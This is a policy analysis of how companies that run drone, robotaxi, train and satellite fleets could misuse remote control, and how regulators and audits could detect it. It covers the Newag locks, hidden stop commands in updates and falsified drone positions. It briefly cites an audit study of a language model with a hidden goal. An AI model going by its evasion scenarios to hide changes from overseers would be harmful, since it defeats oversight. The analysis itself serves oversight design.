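The delays are a good reason, because a private company was holding up flights the regulator had already approved. The point about regulators is true of the United States but not of China, where a national standard has required geofencing in small civilian drones since June 2024.

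Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* objected to the timing of DJI's change because a drone had just collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the change, so the old system had not prevented it. But collisions that a geofence prevents never make the news, so one failure is little evidence of how many accidents the blocks avoided. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, as saying that technologies like Remote ID give the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. Authorities use these tools mostly after take-off, whereas a geofence can prevent the flight.

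DJI says it found no evidence that the European change increased risk, but it published no figures. It does not seem to have restored the blocks. The United States has barred new foreign-made drone models, though Americans can still fly the DJI drones they already own.

DJI was free to make this change because it had set the limit itself. It had long described the system as advisory, and it rejected the idea of restricting a drone "based on geography alone". Such a limit would constrain a firm that runs its own fleet even less, because the firm could remove it without needing customers to install an update.

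Waymo would break its permit if it sent driverless robotaxis outside the territory that California has approved. Without that legal limit, the software boundary around its service area would not constrain Waymo, because the company could move it.

### Starlink near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and had no connection near their target. SpaceX can switch Starlink on or off by area, so it can in effect geofence other people's machines that rely on the service.

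Accounts differ on whether Musk turned off Starlink coverage near Crimea or refused to turn it on. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Musk replied that the areas had not been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused their request for it. Fortune (2023) reported Isaacson's explanation that he had mistaken an existing policy for a decision made that night. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that Musk "had already disabled" the coverage before the attack, which differs a little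 from Musk's account.

A later Ukrainian account contradicts Musk. Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024) reports that people involved in the attack recalled the connection stopping abruptly 70 km from the target on the night of 16–17 September. Sevastopol is on the coast, so drones 70 km from it would already have been well inside a 100 km zone. If SpaceX had switched off the whole zone beforehand, the drones should have lost contact sooner. This is only weak evidence that someone cut the connection during the attack, because both figures are round and second-hand.

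Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, answered that civilians and children were dying as a result, according to Snopes (2023).

All accounts agree that Ukraine, while at war, needed SpaceX's permission to use its own weapons near Crimea, and that Musk refused. This gave Musk a great deal of power, but it is doubtful that he used it to coerce Ukraine. He does not seem to have asked for anything in return, and if SpaceX had never offered coverage near Crimea, his refusal resembles a supplier declining an order. His power also diminished once Ukraine had modified its drones.

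A second reported case is more serious because it involves Starlink coverage that troops were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

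Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* adds that the order went to a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, who reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." If this is right, one executive and a few compliant engineers were enough to disrupt an army's communications. That supports the premise of central command, at least for orders that need no new software.

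### The Newag trains

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, sells trains to regional railways, which sometimes hire other firms to service the trains. After such servicing, some of Newag's Impuls trains would not start. SPS, an independent workshop, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why.

*Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) describes reports that the trains' software contained locks that took effect under certain conditions. One was a geofence that disabled a train when its satellite position fell inside areas covering independent workshops. Another applied to trains that had stood still for 21 days. The software also locked one train every year from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021.

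Newag denies putting any locks in the trains. It says its source code contains no such function and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' conclusions credible. Newag weakened its explanation when it sued, because it stated in its claim that the researchers had installed no modified software. They had unlocked trains by changing stored settings, since a new version of the software would have needed certification before the trains could run.

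The manufacturer is more likely than an outsider to have added the locks, because the affected trains belonged to several operators around the country and an outsider would have needed access to all of them. No court seems to have decided the question.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for copyright infringement and defamation. The company wants almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge rejected its request to hold the trial in private.

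Part of the case depends on what counts as a repair. The EU's top court has ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that changing a setting corrected no error, so the researchers had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without understanding the program. There appears to be no judgment in the case yet.

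Poland's National Prosecutor (2024) told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were examining whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. In March 2024 the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a contract for 17 trains in West Pomerania (*Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, 2024). Neither inquiry seems to have produced a public finding about who wrote the locks.

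If the allegations are true, the locks would have pushed railways to buy servicing from Newag by disabling trains the railways owned. This is obstruction, but an unusual form of coercion, because the railways could not give in to a demand they didn't know about. They might have concluded that rival workshops did bad work. A secret lock can win customers this way, but it could hardly be used to get a law changed.

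The case also shows how safety arguments can return control to the manufacturer. Newag (2025) argued that operators should withdraw any train with unauthorised changes until the software licence holder had checked it. That is sensible in general, but here it could leave railways dependent on the company they suspect. Woźniak suggests that public buyers insist on the source code and the right to modify it. A railway could then look for locks before it needed to remove them.

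### Boundaries that officials can set

California now lets public officials set some of the limits on where driverless vehicles may operate. Since 1 July 2026, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777, has allowed police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers to send a driverless-vehicle firm an emergency geofencing message. The message specifies where the restriction applies, for example by address or coordinates, and how long it will last. The firm then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

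California law gives a firm two minutes to instruct its vehicles to detour around an area or leave it. FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* incorrectly reports that the vehicles themselves must do so within that time. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the law's wording after some commenters complained that draft regulations went beyond the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The weaker rule is reasonable for a car stuck in traffic, which can't leave on command, but it also gives an unwilling firm something to argue about.

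Officials' emergency messages go to the firm, and only the firm can pass them on to the cars. If the firm were deliberately blockading an area, the police would be asking it to end its own blockade. It could refuse, or pass on the instruction but quietly leave the cars where they were. Officials can send these messages only in emergencies, so they couldn't use them to keep a permanent zone clear around a parliament.

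The rule would still help. A firm that ignored a direct order would find it harder to blame a glitch, and the city would know within minutes that it needed tow trucks. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV can restrict or suspend a firm's permit for violations. It can also limit the size of a fleet and where it operates when public safety requires it. These penalties matter to a firm that wants to keep operating in California, but they can't move a car that is already blocking a gate.

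Vermeer and colleagues propose requiring mobile robots to carry receivers for keep-away signals, which transmitters at places like oil refineries would broadcast to any robot nearby. A site could then mark its own boundary without needing the manufacturer to relay a message or supply a map, and without satellite positioning. They also suggest receivers for remote shutdown. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to await repair.

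Under the proposal, the manufacturer would no longer control the map, but it might still control whether its robots obey it. If the signal is only an input to the driving software, the manufacturer can send an update that makes the robots ignore the signal. A hijacker who could rewrite that software could do the same.

### A limit the firm can't remove with an update

The receiver would bind the firm only if it acted directly on the brakes or motors, through a separate circuit that the driving computer can't override. British trains carry a similar receiver. If a train passes a red signal, equipment beside the track triggers the receiver, which applies the brakes whatever the driver does. People can still bypass this protection. The crew of a charter train did so in March 2015, and the train ran past a red signal onto a junction. A court later fined the operator £200,000.

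Even so, a separate circuit would make misuse much more work. A firm could no longer disable the limit across its fleet with one update, because mechanics would have to alter each car. If that took an hour per car, altering the 1,200 Waymos around San Francisco would take 30 mechanics a 40-hour week, and any of them could refuse or call the police. Inspectors could also test the limit without reading any code, by driving randomly chosen cars from the depot up to a transmitter.

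The outside body that would hold a software key could also approve changes to the circuit's program. Without this check, the firm might regain control by updating the receiver.

The design has problems of its own. If two hundred cars stopped at the edge of a protected zone around parliament, they would leave its gates clear but jam the surrounding streets, so the circuit would need to let them turn back. A drone that lost power at a boundary could fall on someone. Whoever controlled the transmitters could also stop other people's machines, which is itself a coercive power. A thief could use a stolen transmitter to trap a passenger, or a government could use one to shut a firm out of a district until the firm cooperated. Cryptographic signatures would make signals harder to fake, and a public record of every use would make official abuse easier to detect.

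Keep-away zones also protect only marked places. They suit refineries, hospitals and parliaments, but they would do little for a journalist whose street the cars are allowed to use, and they could not stop a blockade at a junction a few hundred metres outside the zone.

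## Government oversight of over-the-air software updates

A firm that can update its machines can remove most limits that exist only in software. The argument's third premise, concealment, is that nobody outside the firm would notice the update. For software, that is largely true in the United States, where a firm can change how thousands of cars drive without first telling the federal government. It is less true in Europe and China, where the firm would probably have to mislead officials in writing to hide such a change.

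Cryptographic signing lets officials check that an update is authentic, but checking what the update will make a car do is much harder. Signing does not protect against misuse by the company that owns the fleet, because a hostile update from that company would also pass the authenticity check.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The European Union, Japan and many other countries require carmakers to get each model approved before selling it, a system called type approval. United Nations Regulation 155 extends type approval to cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 extends it to software updates.

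Both the security rule and the update rule rely on audits of the maker's processes. The approval authority examines how the maker manages security and updates, and interviews the people involved, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. In the EU, the security rule has applied to existing models as well as new ones since July 2024. The update rule has applied to new models since the same date, and since July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect approved features. A certificate for a maker's update process lasts at most three years, according to Intecs Solutions' *R156* (2021).

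Regulation 155 mainly protects against attacks by outsiders. It requires makers to show that they manage the risk of attack, including risks from their suppliers. Because the regulation relies on makers to provide the defense, it offers little protection against an attack by the maker itself.

Regulation 156 is more useful here because it makes the manufacturer record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems are type-approved, and confirmation that the update passed its tests (Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021)). The manufacturer also judges whether the update affects the car's approval, as the software company itemis explains. An update that does so requires an extension or a new approval, according to Zastrow (2021), but the manufacturer can generally send out any other update without asking anyone.

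A software identification number, or RXSWIN, links an approval to particular software. For steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79, the number starts with "RX79", followed by the maker's code for the software version, according to the certification company UL Solutions. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. If a car doesn't store these numbers, the maker must declare its software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever a version changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a proposal to drop the repeated declarations, which would leave the authority with less information about each release.

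The maker chooses the RXSWIN, so an inspector cannot detect a hidden software change by reading it. Regulation 156 also requires a register of the software covered by each RXSWIN, including check values calculated from the files. Comparing a car's files with the register could expose an undeclared change, but the maker keeps the register and the authority has to ask to see it.

### Recalls, crash reports and permits in the United States

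American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to get approval for a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mostly after something has gone wrong. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and must also fix it.

NHTSA also collects crash reports on driverless cars. A report on a Waymo that collided with a cyclist in Palo Alto in December 2025 gives the car's speed, whether its driving system was on, and a short account of the collision (NHTSA). A car that blocks a street without hitting anything wouldn't lead to such a report.

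NHTSA can demand much more when it investigates. That same month, it asked Waymo for information on every alleged incident of its cars passing a school bus while children were getting on or off (NHTSA). Investigators could probably demand software records too, but they would first need a reason to look.

California also requires permits for autonomous vehicles, which depend mainly on the type of vehicle and where it drives. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the company sought approval for a revised passenger safety plan in January 2026 because the state had approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, and a larger territory. Routine software releases don't seem to need a new permit.

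Recall filings contain little information about the software itself. In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists incidents and committee meetings, and describes in a few sentences how the new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. The field for the cause of the defect is blank, and the report includes no code or test results.

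NHTSA checks that companies complete their recall reports. Waymo didn't have a permanent fix ready for its May 2026 recall over flooded roads, and NHTSA told the company to describe the fix in an amended report. But the agency has no routine way to check that such a description matches the software in the cars.

An operator's recall also involves fewer outsiders than a carmaker's. When a carmaker recalls cars it has sold, it has to write to the owners, who may notice if the update does something the letter didn't mention. Waymo reported that it didn't need to notify owners or dealers of the construction-zone recall because it owned all the cars.

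### The November 2026 recalls

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. The first concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The fault came to light when a Waymo crashed after following an officer's directions and then temporarily losing sight of the officer (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo had finished updating its cars' software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

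The second recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo sent out an update on 6 November meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three of them drove into coned-off lanes three days later. Another then tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company soon stopped using freeways nationwide.

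That withdrawal was the interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one when it filed. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that none of this required taking the cars out of service. The recall consisted of a software change followed by paperwork.

The June recall had addressed nearly the same fault. Waymo finished installing the fix on 29 June and described it in a report submitted to NHTSA on 2 July. The fix sounded adequate in the report, but by October Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again.

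In October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta, NHTSA began investigating how the company's cars behaved around school buses. A school district in Austin sent the agency a list of 19 incidents (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed it (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

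In these cases Waymo was cooperating and had no evident reason to hide the problem. Journalists, a school district and police officers still supplied much of the evidence, because they could see the cars driving improperly. They would not be able to observe a hidden command that changed nothing until someone used it.

### Filing and approval in China

China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. Since 2022, its industry ministry has required carmakers to file their updates. A carmaker can release a minor update after filing it, but must submit test evidence if the update affects safety. It needs the ministry's approval if the update affects automated driving in which no person is in charge.

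The ministry tightened this system in February 2025 in a joint notice with the market regulator, which handles recalls. The notice brought driver-assistance software under closer supervision and barred makers from using updates to conceal defects. In April, a few weeks after three students who had been using a Xiaomi car's driver assistance died in a crash, the ministry told carmakers to stop testing unfinished features on customers. A mandatory national standard for software updates has applied to new models since January 2026 and will extend to existing ones in 2028.

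These rules may not fully cover robotaxis. They were written for carmakers that sell approved models, but many Chinese robotaxis run on local testing or demonstration permits, whose conditions vary by city. Baidu's driving software may therefore face closer scrutiny in some cities than in others.

### Robots and drones

Regulation 156 covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers, tractors and the equipment that tractors tow. It doesn't cover humanoids, warehouse robots, pavement robots or drones, so a humanoid that works among people may come under looser update rules than a farm trailer.

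Two European laws are filling part of this gap. New machinery rules, due to apply from January 2027, require machines to record changes to safety-related software. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has required makers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 2026, and applies in full from December 2027. Like Regulation 155, it mostly addresses threats from outsiders. Neither law requires a robot maker to get each update approved.

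Delivery drones are a partial exception in the United States, because the aviation regulator, the FAA, approves the aircraft and how companies fly them. In early 2025 Amazon paused its drone deliveries to fix a fault in how its aircraft measured altitude, and resumed after the FAA approved the changes. Consumer drones have no equivalent check, and DJI removed its no-fly blocks across the United States with an update that no regulator had to approve.

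### A hostile update under each system

Suppose a robotaxi firm wants all its cars to stop wherever they are when they receive a secret command. It hides the code for this in a routine release that also improves how the cars handle roadworks.

| System | What officials receive before release | What might reveal the command before its use | What would reveal it during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under Regulations 155 and 156 | A request for approval, if the firm admits that the update affects approved features; otherwise perhaps a version number | An audit that compares the firm's records with the software | Stopped cars |
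| United States | Nothing | An employee who reports it | Stopped cars, then crash reports if anyone is hurt |
| California | Nothing, unless the vehicle or territory changes | An employee who reports it | Stopped cars, and firefighters' calls to the company |
| China | A filing, with test evidence or a request for approval | An official who examines the code as well as the tests | Stopped cars, on the live map of their positions |

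Under the European and Chinese systems, the firm would have to lie by describing the release as a roadworks improvement and omitting the command. The employees who prepare the filing would have to either know about the command or believe the false account, so more people might refuse to take part. The filing would also be a document that prosecutors could use later. In the United States, the firm could keep quiet without making a false statement.

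Tests alone probably wouldn't find a hidden command. Volkswagen's emissions software had to detect an official test to pass it, but a car programmed to respond to a secret signal wouldn't need to, because it would behave normally until the signal arrived. An inspector could drive it for a month and notice only that it handled roadworks better.

If an update made a firm's cars ignore police hand signals all the time, officers would complain within days, as they might about an innocent fault. But a firm planning coercion has no reason to reveal a change early. By the time the cars stopped, officials would be facing a blockade, and a recall would be of little use.

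None of these systems would detect a firm sending its cars to a parliament, because the cars could drive there on approved software. In China, cars in test programmes transmit their positions to the authorities, so officials might at least see them gathering.

### Updates by cable only

Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots take updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. They argue that robots would get regular updates, including urgent repairs, and that none would change its software in the middle of a job. They also argue that outsiders would find it harder to slip in their own software.

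Requiring updates by cable would be a small burden for a robotaxi firm. Its cars already return to depots to charge, and Waymo took 13 days to update its fleet in June without such a rule, so updating by cable might not be slower. It would be a nuisance for people who own their cars and charge them at home.

The rule is aimed at hijackers, and it would restrain the firm itself only if someone else ran the charging stations. An independent body could control the part of the charger that delivers software and hold back any release the regulator hadn't seen. That body would need staff who could respond quickly to an urgent fault.

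The rule would also have to allow some wireless changes. A robotaxi must receive news of a closed street within minutes, and Waymo's interim remedy in November was to stop sending its cars onto freeways. Exempting any change that makes the cars more cautious could also exempt a command to stop. A safer exemption would list the kinds of data a firm may send, such as closed roads and destinations, and exclude anything that alters how the car responds to that data. The firm could still misuse the permitted data by marking every road as closed.

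### Code audits and public release logs

An independent auditor who could read the software might find a stop command that road tests had missed. A fleet's cars share their software, so one audit of a Waymo release could cover thousands of them, which makes the number of robots to inspect less of a concern here.

The harder problem for an auditor is understanding the software. Much of a car's driving software consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned values rather than on instructions a person could follow line by line. In Anthropic's hidden-goal test, the only team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. An auditor of driving software would therefore need the training data and the tools used to build each release, which firms count among their most valuable secrets.

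Audits also take time. If an auditor had needed two weeks to approve Waymo's fix for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, the cars would have spent two more weeks with a fault that had already contributed to a collision. A regulator could let firms release urgent fixes first and audit them afterwards, as long as firms couldn't label every release urgent.

A public log would be cheaper and faster. Before each release, the firm would publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the software files. Changing even one character of the files would produce a different fingerprint. The log would link the entries by calculating each new one from the release and the entry before it:

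entryₙ = hash(entryₙ₋₁, releaseₙ)

If a firm later tried to replace an old release in its log of software releases, that entry and all later ones would change, and anyone with a copy of the log could see the change. The firm could keep the code itself secret, as long as an outside body held a copy of the code for investigators.

Web browsers already use logs built on a similar principle. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to identify websites, and created a false one for Google. Chrome and Safari now reject new certificates without evidence of public logging, so a false certificate is much harder to use in secret.

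A log wouldn't explain what a release does. It would show when the firm had changed its software and would stop it from secretly giving some cars a different version, provided that someone checked the cars. Few checks would be needed. Suppose that 200 of the 1,200 Waymos around San Francisco were running unlogged software and an inspector picked ten cars at random. The chance of finding at least one of the 200 would be about

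1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%,

and with twenty cars it would be about 97%. One inspector could probably check that many in a day.

The inspector would need a reliable way to identify the software, though. A version number read through the diagnostic port comes from the car's computer, and hostile software could report the old number. The fingerprint would be much harder to fake if a separate chip that the firm couldn't reprogram calculated it when the car started. Without such a chip, the inspector would have to copy the files directly from the car's storage.

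## Tracking private drones through Remote ID and traffic management

A firm can't hide fifty drones in the air as easily as a change to its software, because American law requires nearly every drone to report its identity and position by radio. This weakens the premise of concealment for drones but doesn't eliminate it, because the firm may have designed the equipment that sends the signals, and the signals don't reveal what a drone is about to do.

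### What a drone broadcasts

The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast Remote ID from take-off until they shut down. At least once a second, a drone with built-in equipment sends:

- its serial number, or a temporary session ID
- its position, altitude and velocity
- the location of its control station
- the time, and whether it is in an emergency

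The drone's broadcast position must be within 100 feet of its true position 95% of the time. The drone must be unable to take off if its Remote ID equipment isn't working, and the pilot must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops in flight. Owners of older drones can add a separate module, but they must then keep the aircraft in sight, which rules out using the module for a delivery network.

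The control station's location helps police find a hobbyist, who is usually nearby. It helps less with a delivery drone that flies itself, because the person supervising it may be in another state.

Remote ID signals travel by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive them. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, gives a range of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in built-up areas and 7 (13 km) in the countryside. The estimate comes from Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the study's receivers. The United States has no consolidated network of receivers, so if no one nearby receives a broadcast, it leaves no record.

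The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet to a service provider, which would have let officials follow them from a distance. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2021, having underestimated the practical difficulties, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The European Union uses both broadcast and network identification. Since January 2024, most drones there have had to broadcast their identity and position, much as in the United States, along with the operator's registration number. In zones called U-space, drones must also send their identity and position over a network, so the authorities can see them without a receiver nearby.

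### Linking a drone to its owner

A phone can pick up a drone's serial number, but only the FAA can match the number to a registered owner. In January 2024, police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's identity. These agents covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response. Local police also knew little about Remote ID.

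Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorized users look up registrations directly, and in March it showed police at a conference how to see the registration details of drones flying nearby. But the Justice Department opted out of the tool and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data, according to GAO's follow-up. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but in early 2026 GAO was still waiting for confirmation.

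Slow access matters less for a corporate fleet than for an unknown hobbyist, since police can often recognize a delivery company's aircraft by sight and need the serial number mainly as evidence. If a company's drones followed a journalist, she could record their signals on her phone and show that the same few aircraft kept returning to her street. The company could reply that they were delivering to her neighbours, but it would have to produce the order records to support this.

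### How many drones comply

In April 2025, about 50% of the drones registered for commercial and other non-recreational flying had Remote ID, as did about 31% of recreational registrations, according to FAA figures in ASSURE. These figures don't show how many drones were actually broadcasting. The study's own sensors can't measure that either, because a Remote ID receiver detects only drones that are transmitting.

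Remote ID equipment may also fail to work as advertised. In early 2024, the detection company SkySafe found major flaws in Autel's Remote ID and minor issues in DJI's, and detected no signal from a drone sold by EXO, according to ASDNews (2024). SkySafe sells other ways to find drones, so it had a reason to stress these failures. Manufacturers may have fixed some of them since.

Large delivery companies probably comply much better, because the FAA approves their operations individually and they have a lot to lose. But poor compliance by everyone else would help a company that decided to cheat, because a drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID is a weaker warning sign when many harmless drones don't broadcast it either.

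### Sharing flight plans

Most commercial drones in the United States can't fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. FAA approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to an audit by the transportation department's inspector general described in McNabb (2025), *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*.

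The same audit found that the FAA could analyze its data better. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, the agency's main trial programme recorded 70,563 flights in its first phase, from 2020 to 2024. Zipline is seeking approval for nearly twice that many deliveries a day in Arizona.

Air traffic controllers couldn't direct large numbers of drones by voice, so companies are developing automated traffic management. Before a flight, the operator's software describes which blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. A shared index shows which other providers have flights in the area, and the operator's provider gets the details from them. If two plans conflict, one operator changes its route or waits. In 2024 the FAA authorized Wing and Zipline to share airspace around Dallas this way.

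The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. It covers uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. It would also regulate the private companies that supply traffic data, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*.

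The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave the agency 16 months to finish the rule. On 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, the final rule was still under White House review, which had begun in July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). One disputed provision would make some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones.

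The delay also affects police. GAO asked the FAA in 2024 to find a way to provide live, networked data on drone locations, and in May 2026 the FAA said the final rule would do so.

U-space regulation is more advanced. Within a U-space zone, a certified service provider must authorize each flight. The provider also handles network identification and warns operators of nearby traffic. But each country decides where to create zones, and by 2025 very few existed, so officials in most European cities still depended on broadcasts directly from drones.

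### When a firm monitors itself

EU rules allow a drone operator to act as its own U-space provider if it meets the certification requirements. The American proposal appears to allow something similar. Large delivery companies have good reason to do this, because they already build software to route their own aircraft. Wing also offers its traffic software to other operators.

The shared index lists where to find information about a flight, but the operator's provider holds the details. A company that acts as its own provider has a conflict of interest, because officials looking at a live map see what the company chooses to send them. It could leave out a drone that is following a journalist, or report its location as the next street.

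An independent provider would make the records harder to alter afterwards, because it would already have a copy. It couldn't prevent false reports, because its data would also come from the company's drones. To detect those, inspectors would need to compare the map with their own measurements. They could stand under a busy route with a camera for an hour, count the aircraft and check that each one had appeared on the map at the right time. This is inexpensive and would probably catch a company that falsified many flights, but not one that falsified a single flight a week.

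### Fifty drones and a government building

If a delivery network launched fifty drones from ordinary sites up to 16 km from a government building, and they flew towards it at 110 km/h, the farthest would take about nine minutes to arrive. A rooftop Remote ID receiver with a range of 5.6 km would detect each drone about three minutes before it arrived.

| System | What officials could see | Earliest warning | If the firm switches off or falsifies the signals |
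|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ID broadcast | Position, speed and serial number of each drone | About 3 minutes, with a receiver at the building | Nothing, or false positions |
| Network identification | The same, on a live map | Up to 9 minutes, from take-off | Nothing, or false positions |
| Shared flight plans | Planned routes and times | Before take-off | Plans for ordinary deliveries |
| Radar and cameras | Small aircraft approaching | About 1 minute, if they detect drones 2 km away | The same as before |

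Even the longer warnings help only if someone recognizes the danger. If Zipline's 130,000 daily Arizona flights were spread over 12 hours and lasted ten minutes each, about 1,800 drones would be in the air at once. The fifty drones would be less than 3% of them, and each could plausibly be making an ordinary delivery until the last minute or two. Software could raise an alarm when many drones converged on one address, but someone would have to set it up beforehand and monitor it.

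Remote ID could even make officials less suspicious of a delivery company's drones. Justice Department officials told GAO that it may help agencies such as the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. That sorting is sensible when the danger comes from an unknown outsider, but the company's drones would be registered and correctly identified, so officials who relied on it would class them as harmless.

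The firm could also switch the signals off or have its drones broadcast false positions. Part 89 requires manufacturers to make tampering harder, but a company that designs its own aircraft knows how to bypass its own protections. Outsiders can broadcast false positions too, since researchers have used cheap radio equipment to fake signals from drones that don't exist.

However, switching off the signals from fifty drones might be a mistake. If officials had network data, they would find fifty aircraft vanishing from the map at once more suspicious than fifty apparent deliveries. A firm that wanted surprise would do better to leave the signals on and change the destinations at the last moment.

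It may not need to hide anything after that, because if the purpose is to frighten the people inside, they have to see the drones and know who sent them. Remote ID would supply evidence for a prosecution, but three minutes is enough time to do little more than move people away from the windows. To do serious damage, the drones would also need munitions, which the authorities have a better chance of discovering weeks earlier.

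### Radar, radio and cameras

Police can also look for drones without relying on Remote ID. Radar works in the dark and doesn't need the drone to transmit anything, but a small drone can look like a bird, and buildings block the view. Radio sensors detect the link between a drone and its pilot. They work well against many hobby drones but poorly against one that flies itself or communicates over the mobile phone network, as a delivery drone might. Cameras can show what kind of aircraft a drone is and whether it is carrying something, if the weather is clear and the camera is pointed at it. The best installations combine all three, which is expensive, so they usually protect only a few important sites.

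Even well-guarded places have struggled to trace drones. Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 days in December 2023, and the military did not publicly identify who was flying them. Reports from the public are even less reliable. During a wave of drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 produced leads worth following. Many people had mistaken ordinary aeroplanes for drones.

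Nobody seems to have measured how often drones fly with Remote ID switched off. The best comparison is with ships, which broadcast a similar position signal. Fernando Paolo and colleagues checked those signals against satellite radar images and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. This shows how incomplete a map can be when it relies on vessels to report their own positions, though it doesn't measure cheating, because many of the missing vessels weren't required to broadcast.

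### Who may stop a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious federal crime. Jamming its radio is usually illegal too, and intercepting its signals can break wiretapping laws. Congress has exempted several federal departments, including Defense, Homeland Security and Justice, from these laws for certain sites and events. In December 2025 it extended a similar exemption to state and local police who complete federal training and use approved equipment. Building owners and private guards are still not exempt.

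A year later the Justice Department clarified which detection technologies police can use without breaking surveillance laws, but approved ways of stopping drones remain limited, according to Wilkinson's *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (2026). In Europe, these powers vary from country to country.

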